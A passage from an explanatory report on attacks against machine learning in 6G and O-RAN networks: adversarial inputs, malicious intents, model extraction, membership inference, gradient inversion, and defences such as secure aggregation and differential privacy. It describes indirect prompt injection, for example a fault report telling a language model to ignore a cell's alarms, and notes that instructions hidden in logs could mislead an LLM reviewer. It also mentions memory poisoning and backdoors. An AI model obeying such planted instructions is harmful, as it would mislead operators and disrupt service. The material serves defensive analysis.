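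Adversarial training also protected the power-saving rApp better than distillation overall, although distillation was more effective against small perturbations. The defenders had an unrealistic advantage in this test because they created their training examples with the same surrogate model that the attacker used.

### Controllers that take instructions in words

In *intent-based networking*, a person or program submits an *intent*, a request for an outcome such as priority for ambulances, and software translates it into network settings. A language model can do the translation or choose the action. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 groups of papers on such systems and distinguished three ways to reach a decision. A system can select from a list of options, generate new settings, or pass the request to a program that computes an answer by fixed rules. An attacker can cause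 a model that selects from approved actions to pick the wrong one, but could cause a model that generates settings to produce some that no engineer had considered.

Most of these systems have also not been tested well enough for fast control. In 50 of the 139 groups, the researchers claim that their system fits a control loop or time limit, but only four support this with suitable measurements. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, each decision met the 10-second limit when requests came one at a time. At about five requests per second, a queue formed and every decision missed the limit. An attacker could perhaps cause the same delay by sending many harmless requests.

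Unlike a numerical perturbation, a crafted instruction works through its meaning. The perturbation for the xApp is a pattern of small changes that means nothing to a person and may fail on another model. An instruction to send all traffic through a certain server is clear, and it does the same harm on any system that obeys it. If the attacker submits this instruction with a stolen password, the translation software translates it correctly, so adversarial training can't help. The system needs to check whether the sender is entitled to make the request and whether the result is safe.

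In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker who has no right to instruct the model hides an instruction in data that it reads. For example, a fault report might contain a sentence telling the model to ignore alarms from a particular cell, and the model may follow that sentence instead of treating it as part of the report. *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) includes this attack in its threat model for 6G, along with the misuse of tools and the poisoning of an AI system's stored memory. Attackers have demonstrated all three against language-model agents in other settings. Memory poisoning can last longest, because the model may act on a false note long after the original report is gone.

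### Malicious intents among valid requests

According to *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025), today's intent-based systems treat each request as authentic, authorised and unaltered. They can check a request's format but not whether someone has tampered with it.

Researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs tested ways to detect malicious requests, or intents. In their scenario, described in Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*, an attacker uses a stolen access key to hide malicious intents among routine ones. The researchers constructed 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. The malicious ones consist of 20 basic attacks and nine variants of each. In one variant, a rule that discards traffic and logs this becomes a rule that discards it with limited logging.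 Both rules are valid, and only someone who knows why the operator wants the log can see the problem.

A classifier that searched for 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10 per cent of malicious intents, although 96 per cent of the intents it flagged were labelled malicious.

The researchers looked at sequences of up to six requests because an attacker's timing might reveal an attack. They tested malicious requests that came at a steady average pace, at random, faster and faster, or more and more slowly. One detector learned from labelled examples and caught about 75 to 96 per cent of the sequences that contained a malicious request. Another, which learned only what normal activity looks like, had the highest detection rate in three of the four patterns but missed about a third of the malicious sequences with steady timing. An older detector that judges each request separately caught about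 50 to 60 per cent of malicious cases.

Part of this improvement may come from counting sequences instead of requests. If a sequence contains two malicious requests and a detector has a 55 per cent chance of recognising each, it has an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one. A person also has to review the whole sequence to find which request caused the alarm.

The labels make the results harder to interpret. To imitate unclear cases, the researchers relabelled 40 malicious intents as harmless and 90 harmless ones as malicious. If the 20 basic attacks and their variants were the only malicious intents, 250 intents were labelled malicious after this change, and more than a third of those were originally harmless. A detector could therefore score well partly by flagging harmless requests.

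Attacks were also far more common in this dataset than an operator should expect. If the 250 malicious intents were spread at random, nearly 80 per cent of six-request sequences would contain at least one. When attacks are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of malicious clients in federated learning. Help Net Security gives neither the false-alarm rate nor the detectors' delay, and the experiments didn't measure what the malicious intents would do to a network.

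### Checks while the controller is running

Gajjar and colleagues suggest checking stored data for anomalies, monitoring applications after admission and regularly reviewing permissions. They leave these defences to future work, so they report no detection rates or delays. The table lists what anomaly detection and monitoring could reasonably detect, and three other checks an operator might consider.

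| Check | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on each stored measurement | Changes made in the database | False data from a compromised base station or processing service |
| Anomaly detection on stored data | Values unlike earlier ones | Small changes and plausible old records |
| Attestation of an application's code | Code that changed after admission | Code that was already malicious at admission |
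| Monitoring of an application's behaviour | Unexpected writes or commands | Misuse of access that the application needs for its job |
| Language model that reads the logs | Unusual sequences of events | Attacks that leave normal-looking logs |

*Attestation* proves to the controller that an application is running the code the operator approved, usually by comparing a digital fingerprint of the code with a stored one. It needs the other checks to support it. For example, in one of Gajjar and colleagues' scenarios, an rApp combines measurements for other applications. If its supplier made it malicious from the start, it would pass attestation. It would also have a valid key to sign its false results, and writing to the database would be normal behaviour for it.

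Signatures seem the most practical choice for the fast controller, because a server can typically check one in less than a millisecond. Anomaly detection must also finish before the xApp reads the record, or it can only report damage that has already begun. A language model would probably be too slow to check records in time. It could still help with a later investigation, but an attacker who can write to the logs could hide instructions for it there.

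An operator can also limit the harm from a wrong decision without knowing how the attacker caused it. A rule in the base station could reject any order to switch off a capacity cell if the base station's own user count shows that the cell is busy. This rule would have stopped the attack on the emulator, even with false data in the database. The rule should be separate from the model, because a model that makes decisions may be bad at checking them. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a decision system asked for a new option in 45 of 48 cases where no available option was suitable, but it referred only 4 of 120 impossible routes to someone else.

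Such a rule protects only against harm that engineers have anticipated. It wouldn't stop an attacker from keeping empty cells switched on, which wastes electricity but leaves every caller with a good connection.

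## Stealing models and recovering training data

An attacker who can read data but not change it can still copy a model or learn about the records it was trained on. The network keeps working normally, so the attack may go unnoticed.

| Aim | Access the attacker needs | What it could reveal in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a model (extraction) | The model's inputs and outputs, or a place in the training group | A vendor's algorithm, such as its method of choosing cells to switch off |
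| Test whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | The record, and the model's confidence or parameters | That a certain phone or site supplied training data |
| Learn a general fact about the data (property inference) | A client's updates, or the finished model | A cell's average load or busiest hours |
| Recover the records themselves (reconstruction) | A client's update and the model it started from | Signal measurements that show where a subscriber goes |

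### Copying a model through queries

Tramèr and colleagues' *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that customers of a cloud service can copy its models by sending inputs and reading the answers. Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on two providers, BigML and Amazon. The attacks work best if the service returns a confidence score with each answer.

Suppose an interference detector has two inputs and calculates its confidence $p$ from

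$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b.$$

The attacker sends (0, 0) and gets a confidence of 11.9 per cent. The left side is then -2, so $b=-2$. The input (1, 0) returns 73.1 per cent, which makes the left side 1 and $w_1=3$. The input (0, 1) returns 4.7 per cent, which makes the left side -3 and $w_2=-1$. The attacker has the whole model after three queries. A model of this type with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries.

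If the service returns only labels, the attacker can still train a copy of the model on them, but less effectively. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), some of Tramèr and colleagues' other attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks.

Neural networks have far more parameters and no such simple equations, but an attacker can copy a network's behaviour without recovering its parameters. In *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) simulated a base station that recognises authorised devices by their signals, using a neural network with 32 inputs and about 23,700 parameters. Their attacker listened to 1,000 signals, noted which senders got service and trained a surrogate that was almost 100 per cent accurate. Gajjar and colleagues used a surrogate to craft adversarial inputs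 for an xApp, but a rival vendor might instead want to sell the copy.

A malicious xApp may be able to obtain data without querying a model. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) points out that it could search the controller's shared database for leftover training data, or collect the live user data that another application's model reads.

### What clients receive and what listeners can infer

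In federated learning, the server sends a client the current global model in every round, so the client can copy the model without querying it. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that an attacker normally has some access to the parameters. An operator that joins a training group with a single radio site gets the same copy as one that contributes thousands. Only a contract or a restriction on the client's hardware can stop an operator from keeping the model.

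Someone outside the group can learn something about the model from the timing and size of transmissions. A 5G base station announces without encryption which device may transmit and how much. Federated learning produces a regular pattern of a download, a pause for training and an upload. The size of the upload depends on the number of parameters (about 4 megabytes for a million parameters at four bytes each), and the length of the pause depends on how much computation the model needs.

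In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) recorded these announcements on a real 5G test network with three training devices. From five minutes of recording, their classifier usually identified which of three families of neural network a device was training, with an average F1 score of 0.930. The temporary identifiers in the announcements change, but in one recording the method correctly matched all eight identifiers to the three devices.

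The result reveals a model's general type, not its parameters, but that could help an attacker choose a suitable surrogate. Shuvo and colleagues also tested a simpler method adapted from *FLARE* (2025), an earlier attack on Wi-Fi, and it scored 0.834. A busy cell with many devices and other traffic would be harder to attack than this test network. Clients could also make the attack harder by padding their uploads to a standard size, though this would add traffic.

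### Recognising a record from the training data

Models tend to be more confident about records they have trained on, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains. Training lowers the loss on those exact records, including their random noise. A device classifier might have 99 per cent confidence on a recording from its training set but only 90 per cent on a new recording from the same device. An attacker who sets a threshold at 95 per cent would correctly identify which recording was in the training set. With real models, the confidence scores for training records and new records overlap, so the attacker makes mistakes.

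In Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's simulation, the attacker used the surrogate to decide whether a signal had been in the base station's training set. This is harder than doing the same with a photograph, because the attacker and the base station receive the same transmission through different channels. The attacker was right 88.62 per cent of the time when the authorised devices' signals were strong (10 dB above the noise) and 77.01 per cent when they were weak (3 dB), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

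Much of this success may come from recognising devices rather than individual recordings. When authorised and other devices had the same power and differed only in phase, the attack's accuracy fell to 62.83 per cent. A follow-up, Shi and Sagduyu's *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (2021), reports 97.88 per cent accuracy, but the same doubt applies because all the signals from outside the training set came from a separate device in another location. Learning which devices an operator has enrolled is still a breach of privacy, and it could help an impostor imitate them.

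Shi and Sagduyu also tested a defence that slightly changes the confidence scores without changing the classifier's decision. It cut the attack's accuracy from 97.88 to 50 per cent. In the harder setting, where the same devices produced signals inside and outside the training set, it cut accuracy by only about 5 per cent. The attacker had learned from unaltered scores and did not adapt to the defence. A base station could avoid the problem by not sending scores.

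Federated learning gives an attacker much more information, because the server and the other clients see the model in every round and can track how quickly its loss on a given record falls. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such attacks on ten clients that jointly trained an image classifier. The table shows the share of training records each attack identified while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 records that were not used in training.

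| Clients' data | FedMIA-II | SeqMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 12.64% | 11.80% |
| Slightly different | 26.51% | 32.93% |
| Clearly different | 58.57% | 62.01% |
| Very different | 76.01% | 63.77% |

When clients' data are similar, a model trained by one client behaves much the same on another client's records, so it is hard to tell which client a record came from. It becomes easier as the clients' data differ more, which is a problem for mobile networks because rural and city-centre cells have very different traffic. But the classifier in this experiment was only 46 per cent accurate on new images in the standard test, so it probably memorised more of its training data than a good traffic forecaster would.

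The attacker's initial pool of candidate records matters too. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training set, FedMIA-II would find about 13 of them when clients hold similar data and about 76 when their data are very different. In each case, it would also wrongly identify about ten other records as training data.

### A cell's load in one number

Property inference can be very simple. Suppose a traffic forecast has a single parameter $b$ and always predicts $b$ Mbit/s. With the loss $\tfrac12(b-y)^2$ averaged over a cell's records, the gradient is

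$$b-\bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the cell's average load. If the server sent out $b=200$ and gets back a gradient of -60, it knows that the average load is 260 Mbit/s. Competing operators that train together may not want to share this figure, and averaging over more records only makes it more accurate.

With larger models, it is harder to read directly from a client's update whether its cell was busy or quiet. An attacker could train the current model on its own records from busy and quiet cells, save the resulting updates, train a classifier to tell them apart, and apply it to another client's update. Unusual clients are probably the most exposed, because the server can learn something about a rural cell's traffic from the same difference that makes the cell look like an attacker.

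### Recovering a record from its gradient

A gradient can contain an exact copy of the record that produced it. Take one linear unit in a model's first layer, which calculates $z=w\cdot x+b$ from the input $x$. For a loss $\ell$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z}\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z}.$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives $x$, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. If a client sends a weight gradient of (1.5, -0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5, its input was (3, -1). In a mobile network, that input could mean that a cell's load was three standard deviations above average and its signal quality one below.

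A second record in the batch can hide the first. If the record (1, 1) adds (0.5, 0.5) to the weight gradient and 0.5 to the bias gradient, the totals are (2, 0) and 1. Their ratio is (2, 0), which matches neither record. But many networks use units that switch off for some inputs. If another unit responds only to the first record, (3, -1), the server can recover that record from that unit's gradients. It can then calculate what the record contributed to the mixed unit, subtract it and recover (1, 1).

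Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeat this subtraction until it yields no more records. They borrowed the idea from a method for restoring lost data packets. They report recovering 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single gradient of an honestly trained network. A server that first tampered with the model's parameters could recover more than 90 per cent of batches of several hundred. They also recovered a complete batch of 64 records from a table of measurements, which is closer to network data than photographs are.

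The attack requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU activations, and the client must send the gradient of a single batch. The device classifier in Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's simulation has such a first layer. If several base stations trained it jointly and each sent one gradient per round, an attacker might be able to recover the signals they recorded.

### Deep networks, large batches and several steps

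For other networks, an attacker can search for a record that would produce the same gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start with a random input $x'$ and label $y'$, calculate their gradient and compare it with the client's. They then adjust both to reduce the difference:

$$\min_{x',y'}\;\lVert\nabla_w F(w;x',y')-\nabla_w F(w;x,y)\rVert^2 .$$

They recovered images pixel by pixel and text word fragment by word fragment. The best defence they found that left training unchanged was gradient pruning, or sending only part of the gradient. Later attacks also combine leaks from several rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

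*CENSOR* (2025) describes a batch of one record as the easiest case to attack. With 100 records of 1,000 values each, the attacker has to find 100,000 unknowns from a gradient of the same length. Several local steps usually make the search even harder, because the server receives only the total change and not the parameters at which the client calculated each gradient. Extra steps don't protect the client if it uses the same single record at every step, because dividing the linear unit's total weight change by its total bias change still gives that record.

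Recent results on local training steps are mixed. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on image models in which clients train only a small set of added parameters. Each client had 16 images and took between two and eight steps before reporting its update. More steps generally made the images harder to recover, but one attack that used extra information about their spatial layout kept improving.

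Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), by contrast, consider it improbable in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that a server that follows the rules could recover images from modern, well-tuned models by searching in this way, even with a batch of one image. Three object detectors resisted their attack under normal training, even though the attacker had the correct labels. One of the three became vulnerable when clients trained it in inference mode.

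This is consistent with Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, which exploits a particular type of first layer and needs no search. Valadi and colleagues also exclude servers that tamper with the model and attackers who already have a good generator of similar data. For a network operator, the model's design and training procedure seem to matter more than the general claim that gradients leak. A small classifier that takes a table of measurements as input could be at greater risk than a large image model.

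Uncertainty about the risk can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict hospital readmissions. The privacy regulator concluded that the local models might expose sensitive data, and the providers did not extend the project. Operators who want to pool subscriber records could face the same concern. Vo and colleagues warn that a server could use devices' received signal strengths to locate them and work out when they transmit. Federated learning is supposed to keep those measurements on the device, but a reconstruction attack would let the server recover them.

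### Intermediate values in split learning

In split learning, the intermediate values that the device's layers send to the server can reveal the input too. For example, if the device's layer turns two measurements into their sum and difference, it sends 2 and 4 for the measurements 3 and -1. A server that knows the layer can recover the measurements by calculating (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and (2 - 4)/2 = -1.

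Deeper layers may discard more of the input, but the server can train a decoder to estimate what is missing. Training requires example inputs and the intermediate values they produce, which the server could obtain by running its own device with the same layers. A decoder can sometimes rebuild an input from very little data. In Zhai and colleagues' simulation of learned CSI compression, the decoder rebuilt the phone's channel estimate from 208 bits with an error of about 8 per cent.

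A dishonest server could also send back false gradients that train the device's layers to preserve more of the input. Unlike in federated learning, where updates stop when training ends, the device keeps sending intermediate values, so the leak continues for as long as the model is in use. However, the device never receives the server's layers, which better protects the vendor's model from copying.

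### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and -1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Calculation | What the server receives |
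|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 10 + 4 | 16 |
| B | 5 - 10 + 7 | 2 |
| C | -1 - 4 - 7 | -12 |
| Sum | 2 + 5 - 1 | 6 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. In practice, the clients calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, which makes each message look completely random.

If B loses its connection after the clients agree on masks, A's and C's messages add up to 4 instead of 1. In protocols for phones, clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. This takes extra messages. In the simplest version, every pair of clients needs a mask, and 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. The updates also get longer. If each client rounds its values to 16 bits, the sum of 1,000 values can need 26 bits, so every client has to send 26-bit numbers.

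The sum can still reveal a client's update. If A and B work with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to find C's. Clients also still receive the global model, which they can copy or use to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop this kind of membership inference, so designers typically combine it with differential privacy.

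### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees. A randomised training method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attack that wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of other records as training data can identify more than 0.27 per cent of the training records.

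The usual method, DP-SGD, shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a size limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. The noise must be large enough to hide the largest permitted contribution, so it also makes the model less accurate. Accuracy falls most on unusual records, because they tend to have the largest gradients.

Secure aggregation can reduce the noise needed to hide each client's contribution. Suppose this takes noise with a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 clients. If the server sees each update, every client has to add that much, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each client can add a tenth as much, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1.

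An operator also has to decide what counts as a record. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one measurement and a subscriber contributes 100 measurements, the guarantee for the subscriber is only $\varepsilon=10$, which allows the subscriber's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. Protecting single measurements also doesn't hide a cell's average load, which hardly depends on any one of them. To hide the load from the server, each cell would have to treat its whole dataset as one record and add much more noise.

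Bai and colleagues found that when all ten clients used DP-SGD, the image classifier's accuracy fell from 46 to 30 per cent. FedMIA-II then identified only 1.44 per cent of training records at the same false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but SeqMIA identified 46.79 per cent, more than without any defence. A guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ would rule out SeqMIA's result, so either the noise gave a much weaker guarantee, with $\varepsilon$ above 6, or the comparison has a flaw.

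Their own defence reduced SeqMIA's success to 0.56 per cent and lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. Clients train on fewer of their records in each round and add noise to their updates that cancels in the sum, much like the masks in secure aggregation. However, the clients have to trust one another, and because the noise cancels, it gives the global model no differential privacy.

### Hiding updates while checking them

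Secure aggregation hides malicious updates as well as honest ones. In the example with three clients, B could replace its 5 with 5,000 and the server would receive another random-looking number. As with over-the-air aggregation, the server couldn't tell who was responsible or use a robust rule such as the median.

Cryptographers have proposed that clients attach a *range proof*, which shows the server that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing anything else about it. Suppose updates may run from -1.6 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. A client can number these 32 values from 0 to 31 and write each number with five binary digits. An update of 0.6 is number 22, or 10110. The client makes a cryptographic commitment to each digit, which hides the digit and prevents the client from changing it later. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they form the number in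 its masked message. An update of -19 is outside the range and has no five-digit binary number, so a client can't produce a valid proof for it.

A range proof therefore enforces the same kind of size limit as in the earlier example with ten clients, but without showing the server the updates. It doesn't help against an attacker who sends 0.6, or against a backdoor that fits within the limits. This simple form also takes a lot of computation, because a model with a million parameters would need five million digit proofs from every client in every round. A client can save work by proving a single limit on the size of its whole update, but this still doesn't show whether the update is honest.

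A server could also run secure aggregation in small groups and compare the group sums, as some over-the-air methods do. In the earlier case of 40 devices in 13 groups, each update would be hidden among only about two others. Larger groups would protect honest devices better, but the attackers could then outvote the honest devices.

A trusted execution environment avoids this compromise. It is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. Clients could send it encrypted updates, and the software inside could inspect each one, apply a robust rule and release only the result. The clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software. Vo and colleagues warn that using such hardware throughout a dense network could be expensive, and that computing jointly on encrypted data instead could be slow. Delay is a particular problem for spectrum sensing, which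 they expect to run in the fast O-RAN controller.

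## Does distributed training widen the attack surface?

A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can write to, read from, or disrupt it. An attacker targeting a jointly trained traffic-forecasting model might write false values into a base station's counters, read the stored training records, or jam the link that carries the model updates.

The argument that distributed training widens this surface has five premises.

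1. More parties can change the model.
2. The server can't see the data they train on.
3. Honest clients send different updates, so malicious ones can hide among them.
4. Every site uses the same model, so damage from one site reaches all of them.
5. Model updates leak information about the training data.

All five are true to some extent, but whether the attack surface is wider also depends on what would replace distributed training. An operator that gives up federated learning can pool its base stations' records in one data centre. Three competing operators that give it up would probably each train alone, because they may not be allowed to share their records. A malicious operator would then have no access to its rivals' models.

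### More parties can change the model

Central training relies on measurements from the same equipment as distributed training. If 100 base stations send their records to a data centre, any of them can send false ones. In Zheng and Li's attack, base stations damaged the traffic forecast this way, without any federated learning.

In federated learning, a station sends model parameters instead of recordings. The detector's threshold is -90 dBm, midway between the average power of idle and busy recordings. If one of 100 stations supplies 1 per cent of the idle recordings and reports them all at -20 dBm, a very strong signal, the threshold in central training moves by $0.01\times80/2=0.4$ dB. In plain federated averaging, the station can move the threshold by any amount. For example, sending a threshold 250 dB too high moves the average by 2.5 dB.

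The server can remove most of this advantage by limiting the size of each update. If the limit is 5 dB and the honest stations return to -90 in every round, the attacker can keep the threshold only about 0.05 dB too high, which is less than the liar achieved in central training without a filter. Models with many parameters are harder to protect, because small changes to each parameter can add up.

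The number of clients also affects the odds. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into each station in a year, independently of the others, the chance of getting into at least one of 100 is

$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%.$$

The chance of an attacker getting into 20 or more clients is less than one in a billion billion. Having many possible targets therefore helps an attacker mainly when one client is enough, as with plain averaging, or when the clients share a weakness, such as identical software from one supplier. That shared software would expose central training too.

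### The server can't see the data

An operator with central records can recheck labels and compare a station's traffic with billing data. If it no longer trusts a station, it can delete all of that station's data and retrain. A federated server can reject an update before averaging it into the model, but later rounds build on every update it accepts. To remove an accepted update, the operator may have to restore an old model and repeat the training since then.

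Seeing the data offers only limited protection, however. Zheng and Li's distance filter usually made the forecasts worse even though it had full access to the records, and inspection wouldn't reveal data that an attacker has poisoned over the air.

Federated learning avoids a central store of raw data that an intruder could copy. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking into that store, and the same chance at each of 100 sites. Central storage then carries a 1 per cent chance per year of losing all 100 sites' data, while local storage carries a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one site's data. The average loss is one site's data per year in both cases, so local storage prevents the worst outcome without reducing the average. The data centre is probably better protected than a radio site, in which case local storage loses more data on average.

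Operators that use federated learning may still have a central store of data. They keep measurements for billing and fault-finding, and 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), a working draft, includes collecting security-related data from the core network and the management system. Federated learning protects a record from a central breach only if the operator hasn't also collected it for another purpose.

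### Honest differences hide malicious ones

A central pool contains the same mix of rural and city-centre records, and a filter on that pool can also wrongly flag records from a concert as an attack. But an engineer can look at the records behind an outlier and check the date against a list of events. A federated server has only the changed parameters, so an engineer can't make that check there.

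This problem is smaller when each client covers many cells. Suppose each client is a single cell, and average load varies between cells with a standard deviation of 30 Mbit/s. If each client were instead an operator with 900 cells from the same mix, the standard deviation between honest clients' averages would fall to $30/\sqrt{900}=1$ Mbit/s, and a false figure would be much easier to spot. This calculation exaggerates the benefit because real operators have different mixes of cells; one may serve mostly cities, for example. Still, the premise is strongest for single cells and phones and weaker for large organisations.

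### One model for every site

Damage from an attack spreads because the sites share a model, which they would also do if it were trained centrally. Separate local models would contain the damage but might be much less accurate, as they were for the vehicles in Demir and colleagues' study.

Federated learning can spread the damage from an attack faster. If clients use each round's global model immediately, one bad round affects every site. In Ferrag and colleagues' experiment, a single round was enough to ruin the model. An operator can prevent this spread by keeping the model in training separate from the model in use and testing each version before release. The test probably won't reveal a backdoor, whether the model was trained centrally or through federated learning.

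### What updates reveal, and to whom

Sending raw records reveals more than sending updates, so the fifth premise counts against federated learning only if someone new receives the information. When one operator trains on its own base stations, the server belongs to that operator, which already owns the records. But when competitors train together, the company hosting the server might work out a rival's average load from a gradient. Secure aggregation would hide that gradient, but it would also hide a malicious update.

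Every client also receives a full copy of the model, whereas an operator that trains centrally can keep the parameters in its data centre and send the sites only predictions. This difference disappears if the model has to run at the sites anyway, as a neural receiver does.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Experiments on malicious clients usually assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients in training. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) challenged this assumption in *Back to the Drawing Board*, arguing that in production systems with thousands to billions of clients, an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1 per cent of clients and control the updates of at most 0.01 per cent. They found that at these shares, federated learning withstood attacks on overall accuracy well, even with simple defences that need little computation,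 such as a limit on the size of updates.

The arithmetic for phones shows why the share matters so much. Out of 100 million phones, 0.01 per cent is 10,000, whereas the 30 per cent in Sun and colleagues' experiment would be 30 million. If the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each round, only

$$1-0.9999^{1000}\approx9.5\%$$

of rounds include a malicious phone at all. With a size limit, a single malicious phone can then move the average by no more than a thousandth of that limit, and the following rounds will mostly correct the error. Without a limit, one appearance can be enough to replace the model, and the attacker would wait only about ten rounds for it. The reassuring result therefore depends on the defence as well as on the small share.

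Later studies give reasons to doubt that the shares will always be so small, or that a small share is always harmless. In Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), the attacker adds fake base stations instead of breaking into real ones. The jammer that Vo and colleagues (2024) describe doesn't need to control any clients, because it falsifies the readings of honest ones.

The 2022 study examined general loss of accuracy, but an attacker may have other goals. In Sameera K. M. and colleagues' study (2025), for example, the attackers targeted a single type of traffic. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models and found that the share of poisoned documents hardly mattered. They trained those models centrally, so it's unclear whether a fixed number of malicious phones could plant a backdoor in a model trained by a very large federated group.

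None of these studies overturns the 2022 result for general accuracy in a large population of phones. Several recent experiments still use shares far above the disputed range, including 20 per cent in Hallaji and colleagues (2025) and 30 per cent in Sun and colleagues (2026). But the 2022 result is weak evidence about small groups. One operator in three is 33 per cent, and even one base station in 100 is 1 per cent, which is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for crafted updates.

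### Base stations, operators and phones

An attacker can increase their share of the training group by inventing participants, which is called a *Sybil attack*. How well this works depends on who runs the group. The costs and shares below are rough estimates.

| Training group | Who can join | What a fake identity costs | Share an attacker could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's base stations | Equipment with the operator's credentials | A stolen key for each station, or a break-in at the system that issues keys | 1% for one station in 100, but far more for a supplier |
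| Several operators | Organisations that the members admit by contract | Little short of founding an operator, so corrupting a real member is easier | A third for one member in three with equal data |
| Millions of phones | Any subscriber's phone that the operator accepts | A subscription and a real or emulated phone | A tiny share, unless identities are cheap |

For one operator's base stations, the most dangerous attacker is probably someone inside a supplier. If a supplier's software runs in 60 per cent of the stations, the author of a malicious release controls a majority of the stations' model updates and can therefore control their median. Central training would not remove this risk, because the same stations would supply 60 per cent of the training records.

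When several operators train a model together, fake identities hardly matter because the members know each other, but each member has a large influence on the result. A member with 60 per cent of the data has 60 per cent of the weight in the average, and robust aggregation rules have few updates to compare. With three operators, the original version of Multi-Krum tolerates no attackers and the median tolerates one. A contract can deter a member from cheating, but it can't stop an intruder who has broken into that member's systems.

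When the participants are phones, having to pay for each fake identity deters large attacks much more than small ones. Suppose a subscription and an emulated phone together cost $10, and 10 million honest phones take part. An attacker who wants fake phones to make up 0.01 per cent of the group needs about 1,000 of them, which cost $10,000. One who wants 20 per cent needs 2.5 million, which cost $25 million. These estimates apply only if the operator doesn't notice so many new subscribers.

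An attacker might also use a false base station to influence genuine phones, which would measure its signals and report them accurately. In February 2026, 3GPP's security group, SA3, discussed whether its 6G study should cover false base stations. According to 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), which records the meeting's decisions, some participants doubted that another study would reach a different result from an earlier three-year one. Huawei and Qualcomm objected to the proposed text, and the group didn't adopt it. At the same meeting, the companies couldn't agree on how to answer a question about user consent for collecting data from phones to train the network's models.

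### How 3GPP admits participants

In the 5G core, network functions authenticate one another with certificates and can use tokens to show they are authorized to call a service. A registry, the Network Repository Function, keeps a profile of each function and issues the tokens. To take part in federated learning, each analytics function (NWDAF) registers what kind of training it can do and whether it can act as a server or a client. The server searches the registry for suitable clients and obtains a token for their training service. Each client checks the token before it trains on its own data and sends back an update.

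These steps keep unauthorised clients out of the group and stop an unauthorised server from instructing a client to train, but they don't check whether a client's update has been manipulated.

3GPP has taken a similar approach to training data from phones. An early draft of its *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) covers data that phones send through the core network to train models that run on phones. This is ordinary data collection, not federated learning. The draft proposes that the network authenticate and authorise each phone, and protect the data in transit against eavesdropping, alteration and replay. It warns that tampering in transit could reduce the quality of the training data, but doesn't list false data from an authorised phone as a threat.

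### What the 6G security study covers

SA3's main document on 6G is a study called TR 33.801-01. The February 2026 draft from 3GPP has seven security areas:

- the overall security architecture
- the radio access network
- communication between phones and the core
- the core network and roaming
- subscriber authentication
- access to network functions for outside applications
- data collection for security monitoring.

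None of them is about AI. The draft says an attacker model should state what attackers can access and where they are, but it leaves the description of attackers blank. Ten organisations at the February meeting wanted to delete that annex and nine wanted to keep it.

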